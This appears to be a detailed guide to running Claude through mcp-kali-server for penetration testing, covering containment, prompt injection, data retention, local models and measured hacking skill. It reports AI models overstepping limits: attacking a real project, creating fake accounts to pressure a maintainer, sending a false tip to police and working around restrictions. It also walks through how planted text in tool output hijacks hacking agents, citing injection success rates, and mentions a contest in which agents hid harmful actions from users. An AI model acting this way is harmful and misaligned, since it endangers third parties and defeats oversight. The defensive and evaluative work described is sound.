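The first case comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had live internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment.

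The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real work. The replay covers only one scenario, but its results are a reason not to rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep Claude within scope.

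The second account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

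A supervised Kali session is safer than the institute's test because the user approves each tool call, the guide's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is older and weaker than Mythos 5, and its safeguards are still on. But Kali normally has live internet access too, and it comes with attack tools or can install them in minutes. If a tester turns on auto-run, which removes the human check, and asks Claude to keep going until it finds a way in, the session becomes much more like the institute's test.

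### Containing a Kali session

Because mcp-kali-server does not enforce the scope, the tester has to set limits outside it, where Claude's commands cannot remove them. The first step is to use an isolated machine, such as a virtual machine or a rented server, that holds only one client's data and no personal files or keys to other systems. After the test, the tester can delete the machine or restore a clean copy.

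The guide's two-computer setup provides some protection, since Claude's commands run on Kali rather than on the Mac where the tester keeps other work. But the Kali machine's address, 192.168.1.30, is typical of a home or office network, so the machine can probably reach printers, file servers and perhaps the Mac itself.

The web service should run under its own account, without `sudo` rights or access to the tester's SSH keys. The tester can keep the `kali` account for administration. Some scans need root, and the tester can run those by hand.

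Outbound network rules are the closest thing to an enforced scope. A firewall that lets the Kali machine contact only the authorised addresses blocks connections to any other address, whichever program makes them and however the command is worded. These rules can be very strict in the guide's setup because Claude Desktop on the Mac handles all communication with Anthropic, and Kali needs no connection to the model. Kali does need to accept SSH connections from the Mac and usually to look up domain names. The tester can install all packages before the test begins.

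The network rules that limit which machines Kali can reach belong on a router, on the computer that hosts the virtual machine or in the cloud provider's settings, because a command run as root could change a firewall on Kali itself. Claude models have worked around restrictions before, so it makes sense to test the rules first by trying to reach an out-of-scope machine that the tester owns.

A firewall has limits, because several websites can share one address and cloud services change their addresses. It also cannot distinguish a gentle scan of an authorised machine from an attack that crashes it, so the tester still has to read the approval prompts.

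Logs don't block any commands, but they let the tester find a mistake and explain it to the client. In Glama's copy, `kali-server-mcp` logs commands only to the terminal, without recording their output or who approved them. A tester should save the log to a file and copy it regularly to another machine, along with the firewall's record of connections.

Somebody also has to read the logs while the test is running. In the Philadelphia case, two months passed before anyone detected and reported the false tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026. Checking the logged commands against the scope each day would reveal an out-of-scope scan much sooner.

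## Can the system under test mislead the model?

Much of what a security tool prints comes from the machine it is examining, so whoever controls that machine can insert text that the model will read. The model may follow instructions in that text as if the tester had typed them, which is known as prompt injection. It may also believe a false statement and repeat it in its report. Researchers have misled hacking agents in both ways, mostly with older models. Newer Claude models resist injection far better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests cover tasks such as coding and browsing, not penetration testing.

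### How text from a target becomes a command

Even the port scan in the Kali guide can return text that someone on the target's side wrote. The service on an open port often replies with a banner, a short greeting that the machine's administrator can change. Web pages, file names, error messages and database records can hold much more text. In the guide's longer example, Claude reads security.txt, a file that contains instructions for reporting vulnerabilities.

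A client has little reason to mislead a tester it has hired, but other people can often write to the client's systems. An intruder may already have broken in, and on many websites any visitor can post a comment or choose a user name. The client's defenders may also run decoys without telling the tester.

An injection would take this path through the Kali setup:

1. The tester asks Claude to examine a website, and Claude calls a tool that fetches a page.
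2. The page contains a passage written for an AI model, and the tool prints it with everything else.
3. The whole output goes back to Claude as part of the conversation.
4. Claude treats the passage as part of its task and makes a tool call that the tester never asked for.
5. If the tester approves the call, or has turned approval off, Kali runs the command.

Only the fourth step depends on the model making a mistake. A language model reads its user's request and the tool's output as one sequence of text. Labels show which part came from where, but they are part of the same input. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) traces the problem to attention, the calculation by which a model decides how much each piece of text should affect its reading of the others. Attention has no separate channel for untrusted text. The paper concludes that injection is a core limitation of current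 models rather than an ordinary bug, so nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text. But a model can learn to give such text less weight, and injection succeeds far more often against some models than others.

An injected instruction could make Claude use `execute_command` to send the tester's SSH keys to a stranger or attack a machine outside the scope, whereas in a chatbot that can only write text it would spoil an answer. Planted instructions are also harder to recognise in security work, because the job is to follow clues on the target. For example, a good tester who finds a password in a file will try it, and the model should do the same.

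### Poisoned results and poisoned tool descriptions

A malicious or compromised MCP server can also plant text in its tool descriptions, which it supplies to the model before any scan begins. Planted text in tool results is the bigger concern for a tester who installs mcp-kali-server from Kali's repositories and points it at unfamiliar machines, because an attacker only needs write access to something the tool reads.

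Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, studied poisoned results in 20 popular MCP servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. They sampled 177 tools and confirmed with controlled tests that 95 were vulnerable. The true number may be higher, because they left out tools they could not test safely.

They counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text could reach the model in a form that still worked as an instruction. They did not require a model to obey it, since that depends on the model and the wording. Their criteria were:

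- how much of the original text survives
- how easily an outsider can plant it
- whether the output is free text or something narrower, such as a number
- whether the tool filters out instructions

Of the 143 tools that the analysis program flagged, 132 passed on outside data without filtering. The program used only the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, yet it flagged 94 of the 95 cases that tests confirmed. The tests did not confirm the other 49 tools it flagged.

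mcp-kali-server was not in the sample, but it would probably fail on all four criteria. Glama's copy returns whatever a command prints, as free text, and the command may have fetched a public web page.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how seven MCP clients handled poisoned tool descriptions in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and checked whether the client followed instructions hidden in the tool's description. The four attacks tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script.

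Claude Desktop, running Sonnet 4.5 as in the Kali guide, was safe against three of the four attacks. Huang and colleagues rated it "partial" on the logging attack because the malicious tool remained available, although Claude did not call it automatically. Cursor, an AI code editor, failed all four tests. Claude Desktop did not check the tool descriptions itself, so it did well because the model refused to cooperate. Four tests are too few to give a failure rate, and a model that rejects an odd tool description may still be misled by a web page it was asked to read.

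### Experiments on hacking agents

The first large experiment on AI agents that hack used prompt injection as a defence. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a program that protects a machine by running decoys on it, such as a file server that lets anybody log in. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's reply, formatted so that a person reading the reply would not see them. The instructions either trick the agent into handing over control of the machine it works from or send it into a "tarpit", an endless fake file system.

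Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three publicly available agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and issued their commands from a Kali machine. They chose three very easy practice machines as targets because an agent that can break in quickly has less time to fall for a decoy. They ran each combination of agent, model, target and defence ten times.

Without Mantis, the agents broke into the target in at least 60% of runs, and usually in 90% or more. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95%. Most of Mantis's failures came when an agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on before receiving any instructions. Agents that did receive the instructions therefore followed them more than 95% of the time.

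Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested CAI, an open-source security agent that Mayoral-Vilches helped create, by having it examine a web server that returned planted instructions. They wrote 14 versions of the attack, most of which disguised the command, and tried each ten times. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91%) succeeded. The most direct versions worked every time, but one hidden in comments worked seven times out of ten. An attack took about 20 seconds on average.

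In the example the researchers describe in detail, CAI was looking for security flaws and treated the planted text as evidence of one. It decoded the hidden command to see what it did and was preparing to run it when the researchers intervened.

Neither experiment had a person approving each command, so the rates do not apply to a supervised Kali session, but they show how an agent on auto-run could have behaved with 2024 and 2025 models.

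### How well do Claude models resist injection?

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and several other models. The results come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, and show how often an attacker succeeded at least once.

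| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark, the best model from another company | – | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

The last column matters more for a penetration test because the model repeatedly reads text from the target. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For Opus 4.8, a *p* of 0.5% gives 7.2% over 15 attempts. The measured 5.5% is lower, perhaps because some test scenarios are hard to attack however often one tries. The published figures stop at 15 attempts, far fewer than the number of tool calls in a full test.

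The Opus 4.8 figures still matter because testers who choose a newer model may get answers from Opus 4.8. When Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a penetration-testing request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most cybersecurity tasks sent to Claude Opus 5.5 also go to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

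Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, reports that Opus 5.5's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's top models in coding and computer-use tests but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

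The same model can resist attacks well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical desktop, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.8 did well in the table above but was much weaker as a browser agent. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked it 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 later resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

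VentureBeat lists four settings in which Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 for prompt injection: tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. The Kali setup looks most like the coding test, since the model reads text and runs commands. But a penetration tester's agent reads files from machines that may be hostile, while a coding agent mostly reads its user's own files. An agent with attack tools and instructions to break in might do worse than any of these results suggest.

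Testers who follow the Kali guide exactly will also be using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from about the same time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test used especially strong attacks, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

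### What do the defences leave open?

Training the model to ignore planted instructions probably explains most of the improvement in Claude's results. It needs no effort from the tester, and it works against attacks that nobody has written a rule for. It still leaves a small failure rate, which anyone can exploit by subscribing to Claude, trying hundreds of wordings in private and planting the one that works. Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5.

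Marking tool output as data takes little effort but gives weak protection. CAI already put such markers around the text from the web server, and the attacks worked anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the markers made the text look trustworthy, but they did not report a comparison without markers, so their experiment does not establish that the markers did harm.

A server can better separate data from instructions by returning less free text. A field that holds only a port number cannot carry an instruction, which is a security argument for the structured output of puffert's Kali server. But version strings, page titles and file names would still be text, and a tester often needs them in full.

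Filters look for suspicious text or commands. After Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning added filters and other protections to CAI, all 140 attacks failed, and the protections added a delay of about 12 milliseconds. But they had designed the filters to stop these kinds of attack, and one filter searched for a phrase from their own planted text. They describe the protection as fragile. Help Net Security reports that, with Opus 5.5, Anthropic introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Such screening is harder in a penetration test, where many legitimate commands look like attacks.

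Requiring approval for each command can stop an injection that has already misled the model, if the tester reads and understands the command. The approval prompt shows the command Claude proposes but not the web page text that led to it. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways to see long values in full, so the harmful part of a command could be out of sight. Testers should look most closely at commands that contact a new address or read files unrelated to the test. If they miss a harmful command, running Kali on an isolated machine limits the damage.

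### False findings planted by a target

A target can mislead Claude without giving it any instructions. If a server's banner falsely names an old version of a program with a known flaw, Claude may report a serious weakness that does not exist. If the banner names a newer version than the one installed, Claude may miss a real flaw, which is worse for the client. Resistance to prompt injection does not help, because the banner contains no instructions. Approval prompts do not help much either, since Claude runs only the commands that the tester wanted.

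Human testers can also fall for false banners and decoys, but they may notice sooner that something is wrong. In the Mantis experiments, no agent that entered the tarpit tried to turn back. The agents kept opening folders with promising names in search of a file that did not exist, even when the tarpit listed thousands of folders at each level. These long listings raised the cost of running the model. Pasquini and colleagues expected a person to become suspicious immediately, but they did not test any people. They measured whether the agents stayed in the trap, but not what the agents would have reported to a client.

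Planted instructions can also target the report, for instance by telling the model to leave out a finding. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition that tested a related kind of deception. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from its user by giving an ordinary reply. According to Gray Swan, which ran the competition, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in three weeks, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and assistants such as email and shopping agents.

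A tester can catch some of these errors by comparing Claude's report with the tools' original output. Glama's copy of the Kali web service does not log that output, so each tool should save it to a file. The comparison reveals findings that Claude dropped or invented, but it cannot expose a false banner, because the file will contain the same banner. For important findings, the tester needs evidence that does not depend on the target's replies, such as the client's own record of which version is installed. Repeating some of the scans that found nothing is also worthwhile, because a client is unlikely to question a clean result.

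## What data leaves the tester's network, and can a local model replace Claude?

In the Kali guide's setup, Anthropic receives everything the tester types and the security tools print. A client's confidentiality agreement may forbid this, whatever Anthropic promises about training and storage. Kali's second guide, published on 10 March 2026, avoids the problem by running a small model on the tester's own computer. The local model completed a simple port scan, but it is far weaker than Claude. With the guide's settings, it can hold the results from only about eight machines.

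### What reaches Anthropic

Four kinds of text pass through Anthropic's servers during a test:

- the tester's requests, which usually name the client's machines
- the list of tools that mcp-kali-server offers
- Claude's tool calls and answers
- the output of every command Claude runs

The tools' output is the most sensitive data that leaves the network. A real test produces a list of the client's weaknesses, although a scan of a public practice machine reveals nothing confidential. Hydra and John the Ripper print the passwords they find, and sqlmap can print rows from a client's database, including personal details of the client's customers.

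SSH does not change this, because it protects only the link between the Mac and the Kali machine. Claude Desktop then sends the text to Anthropic over a separate connection, and the model has to read it to respond.

The approval prompt does not help much either, because it appears before a command runs. Kali Linux shows no second prompt before the output goes to the model, so the tester has no chance to remove a password from it.

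A tester can limit what Claude sees by having tools save their full output to a file on Kali and letting Claude read only the lines it needs. Giving the client's machines made-up names is less effective, because Nmap normally prints a machine's IP address next to its name. Claude becomes less useful as the tester hides more from it.

### Does Anthropic train on the data, and how long does it keep it?

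Kali's developers used Claude's free plan. The paid Pro and Max plans have the same consumer terms, so upgrading to either gives a tester no extra privacy. Business accounts and the API, which other programs use to access Claude, have different terms.

| Account | Does Anthropic train on chats? | How long does Anthropic keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it, with exceptions for feedback and flagged chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training |
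| Team and Enterprise | No, unless the customer opts in | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| API | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days, or no storage under a special agreement |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the consumer retention periods, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the business ones. Enterprise customers can also set their own period, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

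For all these accounts, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. A penetration test involves attack tools and stolen passwords, so it is probably more likely than most work to trigger a flag.

New consumer users choose whether to allow training when they sign up, and existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describe the setting as an opt-out, so a tester should check it before starting. Even with training turned off, Anthropic may train on flagged chats and on chats users have rated. Pressing the thumbs-up button therefore lets Anthropic use the related conversation, which it stores for up to five years.

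Anthropic excludes raw content from local and remote MCP servers from its training data unless someone copies it into the conversation, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Nmap's original report should therefore stay out of the training data. But Claude's answer may repeat the same addresses and flaws, and Anthropic does not explain whether the exclusion covers such a summary. The exclusion also applies only to training and feedback, so a tester cannot assume that Anthropic doesn't store the output.

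Anthropic keeps consumer training data in a "de-identified" form. This may hide which user wrote a chat but still reveal the tester's client, whose domain name could appear throughout the text. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, but an automatic filter may not catch a list of open ports.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training on business customers' content. The exception is the Development Partner Program, which customers can join by changing a setting, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

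### What does this mean for a confidentiality agreement?

A typical confidentiality agreement forbids the tester from sharing the client's information with outsiders without permission. The client's permission to attack its systems doesn't cover sharing the results. Sending scan results to Anthropic could therefore break such an agreement, even if Anthropic never trains on them and deletes them within days.

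Anthropic's terms make the tester responsible for getting permission, because both consumer and business users promise that they have the rights needed to submit their data. ConductAtlas's comparison of policy texts shows that Anthropic made this more explicit in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Under that policy, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's input, and users should check their confidentiality obligations before connecting one. The new policy covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

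Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater, where the law allows such a limit. For a tester on the free plan, the limit is $100.

A business account is easier to defend to a client. The commercial terms treat the customer's content as confidential, limit access to people who need it, and require Anthropic to destroy it on request, except for backups and copies that the law requires. The client still has to accept Anthropic as another company that handles its data.

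Some clients will refuse to let a tester send their data to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes regulated firms that could not use Anthropic's most capable models because of its storage rules. Adding Anthropic as a data vendor would have required these firms to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. A tester working for one of them could run into the same problem.

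Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Such an agreement would not cover the Kali guide's setup, which uses Claude Desktop, even with an Enterprise account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) lists the API, Claude Code and several cloud platforms as eligible for zero retention, while ordinary Enterprise chat keeps standard retention. A tester who needs zero retention would have to replace Claude Desktop with another MCP client, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but could keep mcp-kali-server unchanged.

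Anthropic has set stricter retention rules for its newest models. From 9 June 2026, it kept data from Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would have zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

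Anthropic has since started rolling out an early version to business customers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers must still keep the logs for 30 days. If an automated check finds a problem, Anthropic receives an alert but cannot open the related data. The arrangement changes who stores the text, but the model still processes it outside the tester's network. That may be enough for a bank that objects to Anthropic storing the text, but not for a client that forbids outside processing.

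### Kali's local setup

The March guide replaces Claude with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the model file so that anybody can run it. Kali Linux uses three programs, all on the same Kali machine:

- Ollama loads the model and runs it on the computer's graphics card.
- 5ire provides the chat window and acts as the MCP client, because Ollama did not support MCP itself.
- mcp-kali-server runs the commands, exactly as in the February guide.

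5ire starts `mcp-server` directly, so it doesn't need an SSH connection. The model must support tool calls, and the user must turn on tools for each model in 5ire's settings. 5ire also has an approval setting, which Kali's developers leave "up to you".

The graphics card was a GeForce GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory, a gaming card from 2016. The developers chose three models small enough to fit:

| Model | Parameters, approximately | Size on disk |
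|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:8b | 8 billion | 4.9 GB |
| llama3.2:3b | 3 billion | 2.0 GB |
| qwen3:4b | 4 billion | 2.5 GB |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them generally perform better on knowledge and reasoning tasks. When loaded, qwen3:4b ran entirely on the graphics card and took up 3.5 GB, including 1 GB for its context window and other working data.

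In the demonstration, the developers asked for a scan of scanme.nmap.org on TCP ports 21, 22, 80 and 443. The scan worked, apparently with qwen3:4b. But the request specified the target and ports, so the model only had to choose the scanning tool and copy the values into its arguments. It did not have to interpret results and decide what to try next, which is most of the work in a penetration test.

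### Does everything stay on the machine?

With a local model, the client's data does not have to go to a model provider. The scan still sends traffic to the target, and other software on the machine may contact its developers' servers.

PentestGPT, an open-source testing agent, can use local models through Ollama in its older, interactive mode. But by default it sends anonymous usage data to an outside service, including the target type, session length and tools run, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT*. It does not send command output or passwords, and users can turn the reporting off. A tester can check any local setup by blocking all outbound connections except those to the client's machines and confirming that it still works.

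In the February setup, the chats and approval settings were on the Mac, and the commands ran on a different machine. The March setup puts everything on one machine. 5ire and `kali-server-mcp` normally run under the same `kali` account, so a command from the model could probably read old chats or change 5ire's settings, perhaps including the approval policy. Ollama has its own account, but that does not protect 5ire's files.

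Testers can restore the separation by running the model and the chat program on another computer they control and connecting to Kali over SSH, as in February. Ollama and 5ire have Mac versions. The data would then stay on the tester's equipment.

### How quickly do 4,096 tokens run out?

Ollama gave qwen3:4b a context window of 4,096 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters of ordinary English and often fewer in technical output. The window has to hold the tool definitions, the conversation, the tools' output and the model's reasoning.

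Kali's documentation does not give the size of the tool definitions, but 150 tokens per tool is a reasonable estimate. A rough budget for one scan would be:

| Text | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|
| Definitions of 12 tools | 1,800 |
| The tester's request and 5ire's own instructions | 200 |
| The model's reasoning and answer | 500 |
| Left for tool output | about 1,600 |

An Nmap report on a machine with five open ports, including software versions, is around 600 characters, or 200 tokens, so reports on about eight machines would fill the window. That estimate assumes each tool definition takes 150 tokens. The limit is about 11 machines if each takes 100, and about five if each takes 200. The guide's four-port scan fits easily, but the results for a small office might not.

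qwen3:4b also uses some of this space on reasoning that the task doesn't need. When Kali's developers typed "Hello world!", it wrote about 120 words of reasoning before its greeting.

Once the window is full, chat software commonly drops the oldest messages. These may include the tester's description of the scope, so the model could continue the test without a record of which machines are off limits.

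Servers with more tools would not work at all with this window. Even at 100 tokens each, the 72 tool definitions on puffert's Kali server would take up 7,200 tokens.

The window can be made larger, because 4,096 tokens is a setting and not the model's limit. If the additional 1 GB was all used for the 4,096-token window, the 2.5 GB still free on the card would hold about another 10,000 tokens. The total would then be roughly 14,000, enough for nearly 60 machines by the same estimate. A tester who chose llama3.1:8b, the better model, would have much less room for the window, since its file alone takes up 4.9 GB of the card's 6 GB.

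### Is a local model good enough?

A small local model may be enough for single, clearly worded commands. A tester who knows what to scan but can't remember Nmap's options loses little by using qwen3:4b, and can check the command at the approval prompt. Because the model runs locally, no provider can block the request or withdraw the model halfway through a test.

It is much less certain that a local model can handle longer tasks. Kali's developers did not compare their three models with one another or with Claude, and they gave no success rates. Small models usually know less about particular programs and their flaws, and they are more likely to invent an option or lose track of a plan. The tester will often see an error message if the model invents an option, but nothing alerts the tester to a missed flaw, so it is left out of the client's report.

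PentestGPT similarly supports local models only in its older mode, where a person directs each session. Its autonomous mode runs through Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is weak evidence about local models' ability, because the developers may have chosen those two agents for convenience.

A tester who switches to another developer's model also loses Claude's trained resistance to prompt injection. A local model that follows injected instructions could still make Kali send files to an attacker, so running the model locally is not enough to keep data on the tester's network.

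Far larger open-weight models are available than the three in the guide, so those three do not show the limits of local AI. Before using a local model for a client, a tester can run it several times against practice machines with known flaws and count how many of those flaws it finds and how many false ones it reports. Running the same test with Claude would show how much accuracy the tester gives up for privacy.

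### What hardware would a stronger model need?

Memory is the main obstacle. The model files in the March guide take up a little over 0.6 GB per billion parameters, because Ollama's versions store the parameters in compressed form. At the same rate, larger models would need:

| Parameters | Approximate file size | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 19 GB | One graphics card with 24 GB |
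| 70 billion | 43 GB | One card with 48 GB, or two with 24 GB |
| 120 billion | 74 GB | One workstation or data-centre card with 96 GB |
| 1 trillion | 620 GB | A server with several data-centre cards |

These sizes leave limited room for the context window. To load long scan reports, a tester needs more memory or stronger compression, and stronger compression can make the model less accurate. Many very large models run faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but the computer still has to store the whole model.

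A model that is too big for the graphics card's memory can run partly in the computer's ordinary memory, but more slowly. Macs with Apple chips share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics hardware, so a Mac with 64 GB can run a 43 GB model without a separate graphics card.

Kali's developers warn that local models are "hardware-hungry" and that the tester pays for the equipment and the running costs. Electricity is a minor expense for a graphics card like theirs, which draws at most 120 watts, or about one kilowatt-hour over an eight-hour day. For larger models, the main expense is buying the hardware. A testing company can spread that expense by putting one server on its internal network for all its testers, as long as its client agreements allow the data to be there.

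## How well do language models do penetration testing with Kali's tools?

The Kali guide shows one port scan of a practice machine. The scan proves that the connection works but is almost no evidence of the model's skill, which controlled tests measure better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guide's model, stole data from a simulated company network in two of five attempts, using only a command line on a Kali machine. On a real university network, an agent built from several 2025 models outscored nine of ten professionals, although two of its 11 reports were wrong. By December 2026, OpenAI's best models, with their safeguards off, could take over a hardened simulated network in every completed run.

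mcp-kali-server probably adds little to these abilities. It gives the model access to Kali's tools, and the model has to supply the skill.

### What can a demonstration show?

In the guide's scan, Claude only had to pick a tool and fill in an address. A test of skill would need a network with known flaws, repeated runs and a count of the flaws the model found, missed and reported falsely.

Walkthroughs in which an agent breaks into a practice machine are slightly better evidence. But people often publish solutions to these machines, so the solutions may be in a model's training data, and people who write walkthroughs usually pick a run that worked. Success on a practice machine is also a poor guide to performance on larger networks. The agents in the Mantis experiments, some of them running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually broke into very easy practice machines when there were no decoys. Anthropic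 reported that none of six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed a full attack on any of ten simulated networks when researchers gave them only ordinary tools.

### PentestGPT, from adviser to unattended agent

PentestGPT shows how the model's role in a test has changed. Gelei Deng and colleagues published the original version at the academic conference USENIX Security in 2024. It remains as a "legacy" mode, which Help Net Security describes as three model sessions: one reasons about the test, one generates the next step and one interprets the results. Together they maintain a task tree, an outline of the whole test, while a person directs the work.

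The August 2026 version can run without a person directing it. Claude Code or Codex runs the tools and decides what to try next. In the default mode, the agent scouts the target, attacks it and writes a walkthrough. In a separate mode for penetration tests, it lists the client's systems, looks for flaws and writes a report.

The Kali guide's setup falls between the two versions of PentestGPT. Claude chooses the commands and has them run, as in the new version, but a person makes the requests and approves each command. PentestGPT's history shows that developers now trust models with more of the work, but Help Net Security gives no success rate to show how well the models do it.

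### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Kali machine

In a test very close to the guide's setup, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a plain command line on a Kali machine and had it attack simulated networks of dozens of computers. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed.

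Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an older model on one of the networks, which imitated that of Equifax, the American credit agency that lost the personal data of well over 100 million people in 2017. The toolkit in the table is Incalmo, which turns a broad instruction, such as moving to another machine, into detailed commands.

| Model | Tools | Result on the Equifax simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Command line on Kali | Searched its own machine, never found the targets and gave up |
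| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Incalmo | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command line on Kali | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials |

Sonnet 4.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, because there were only five trials. Its result on the Equifax network was also one of its better ones. Without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested. None of the networks had active defenders.

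Sonnet 4.5 got in because it immediately recognised a flaw that had been public since 2017 and wrote working attack code from memory. Recognising known flaws is a large part of a penetration tester's job, so this is a useful skill, but the result doesn't show that the model could find a flaw nobody had described. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and fix flaws in code and to test simulated infrastructure for weaknesses, but deliberately avoided training it in advanced exploitation or writing malware.

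The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. These are short, self-contained exercises, such as attacking one website. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimated times for the rest. It limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the figure understates what Sonnet 4.5 could do with more.

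A full penetration test usually takes one to two weeks. The 16-minute figure suggests Sonnet 4.5 is most dependable when a tester gives it one small job at a time, as in the Kali guide.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

The best comparison with humans comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Both the professionals and the agents worked from a Kali machine. The professionals worked for up to ten hours and received $2,000 each.

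The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, which can work in parallel, and a separate module checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and a mixture of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models as the supervisor. Each version ran once for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

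They scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and seriousness. The table shows the top and bottom professionals and every agent that found anything.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
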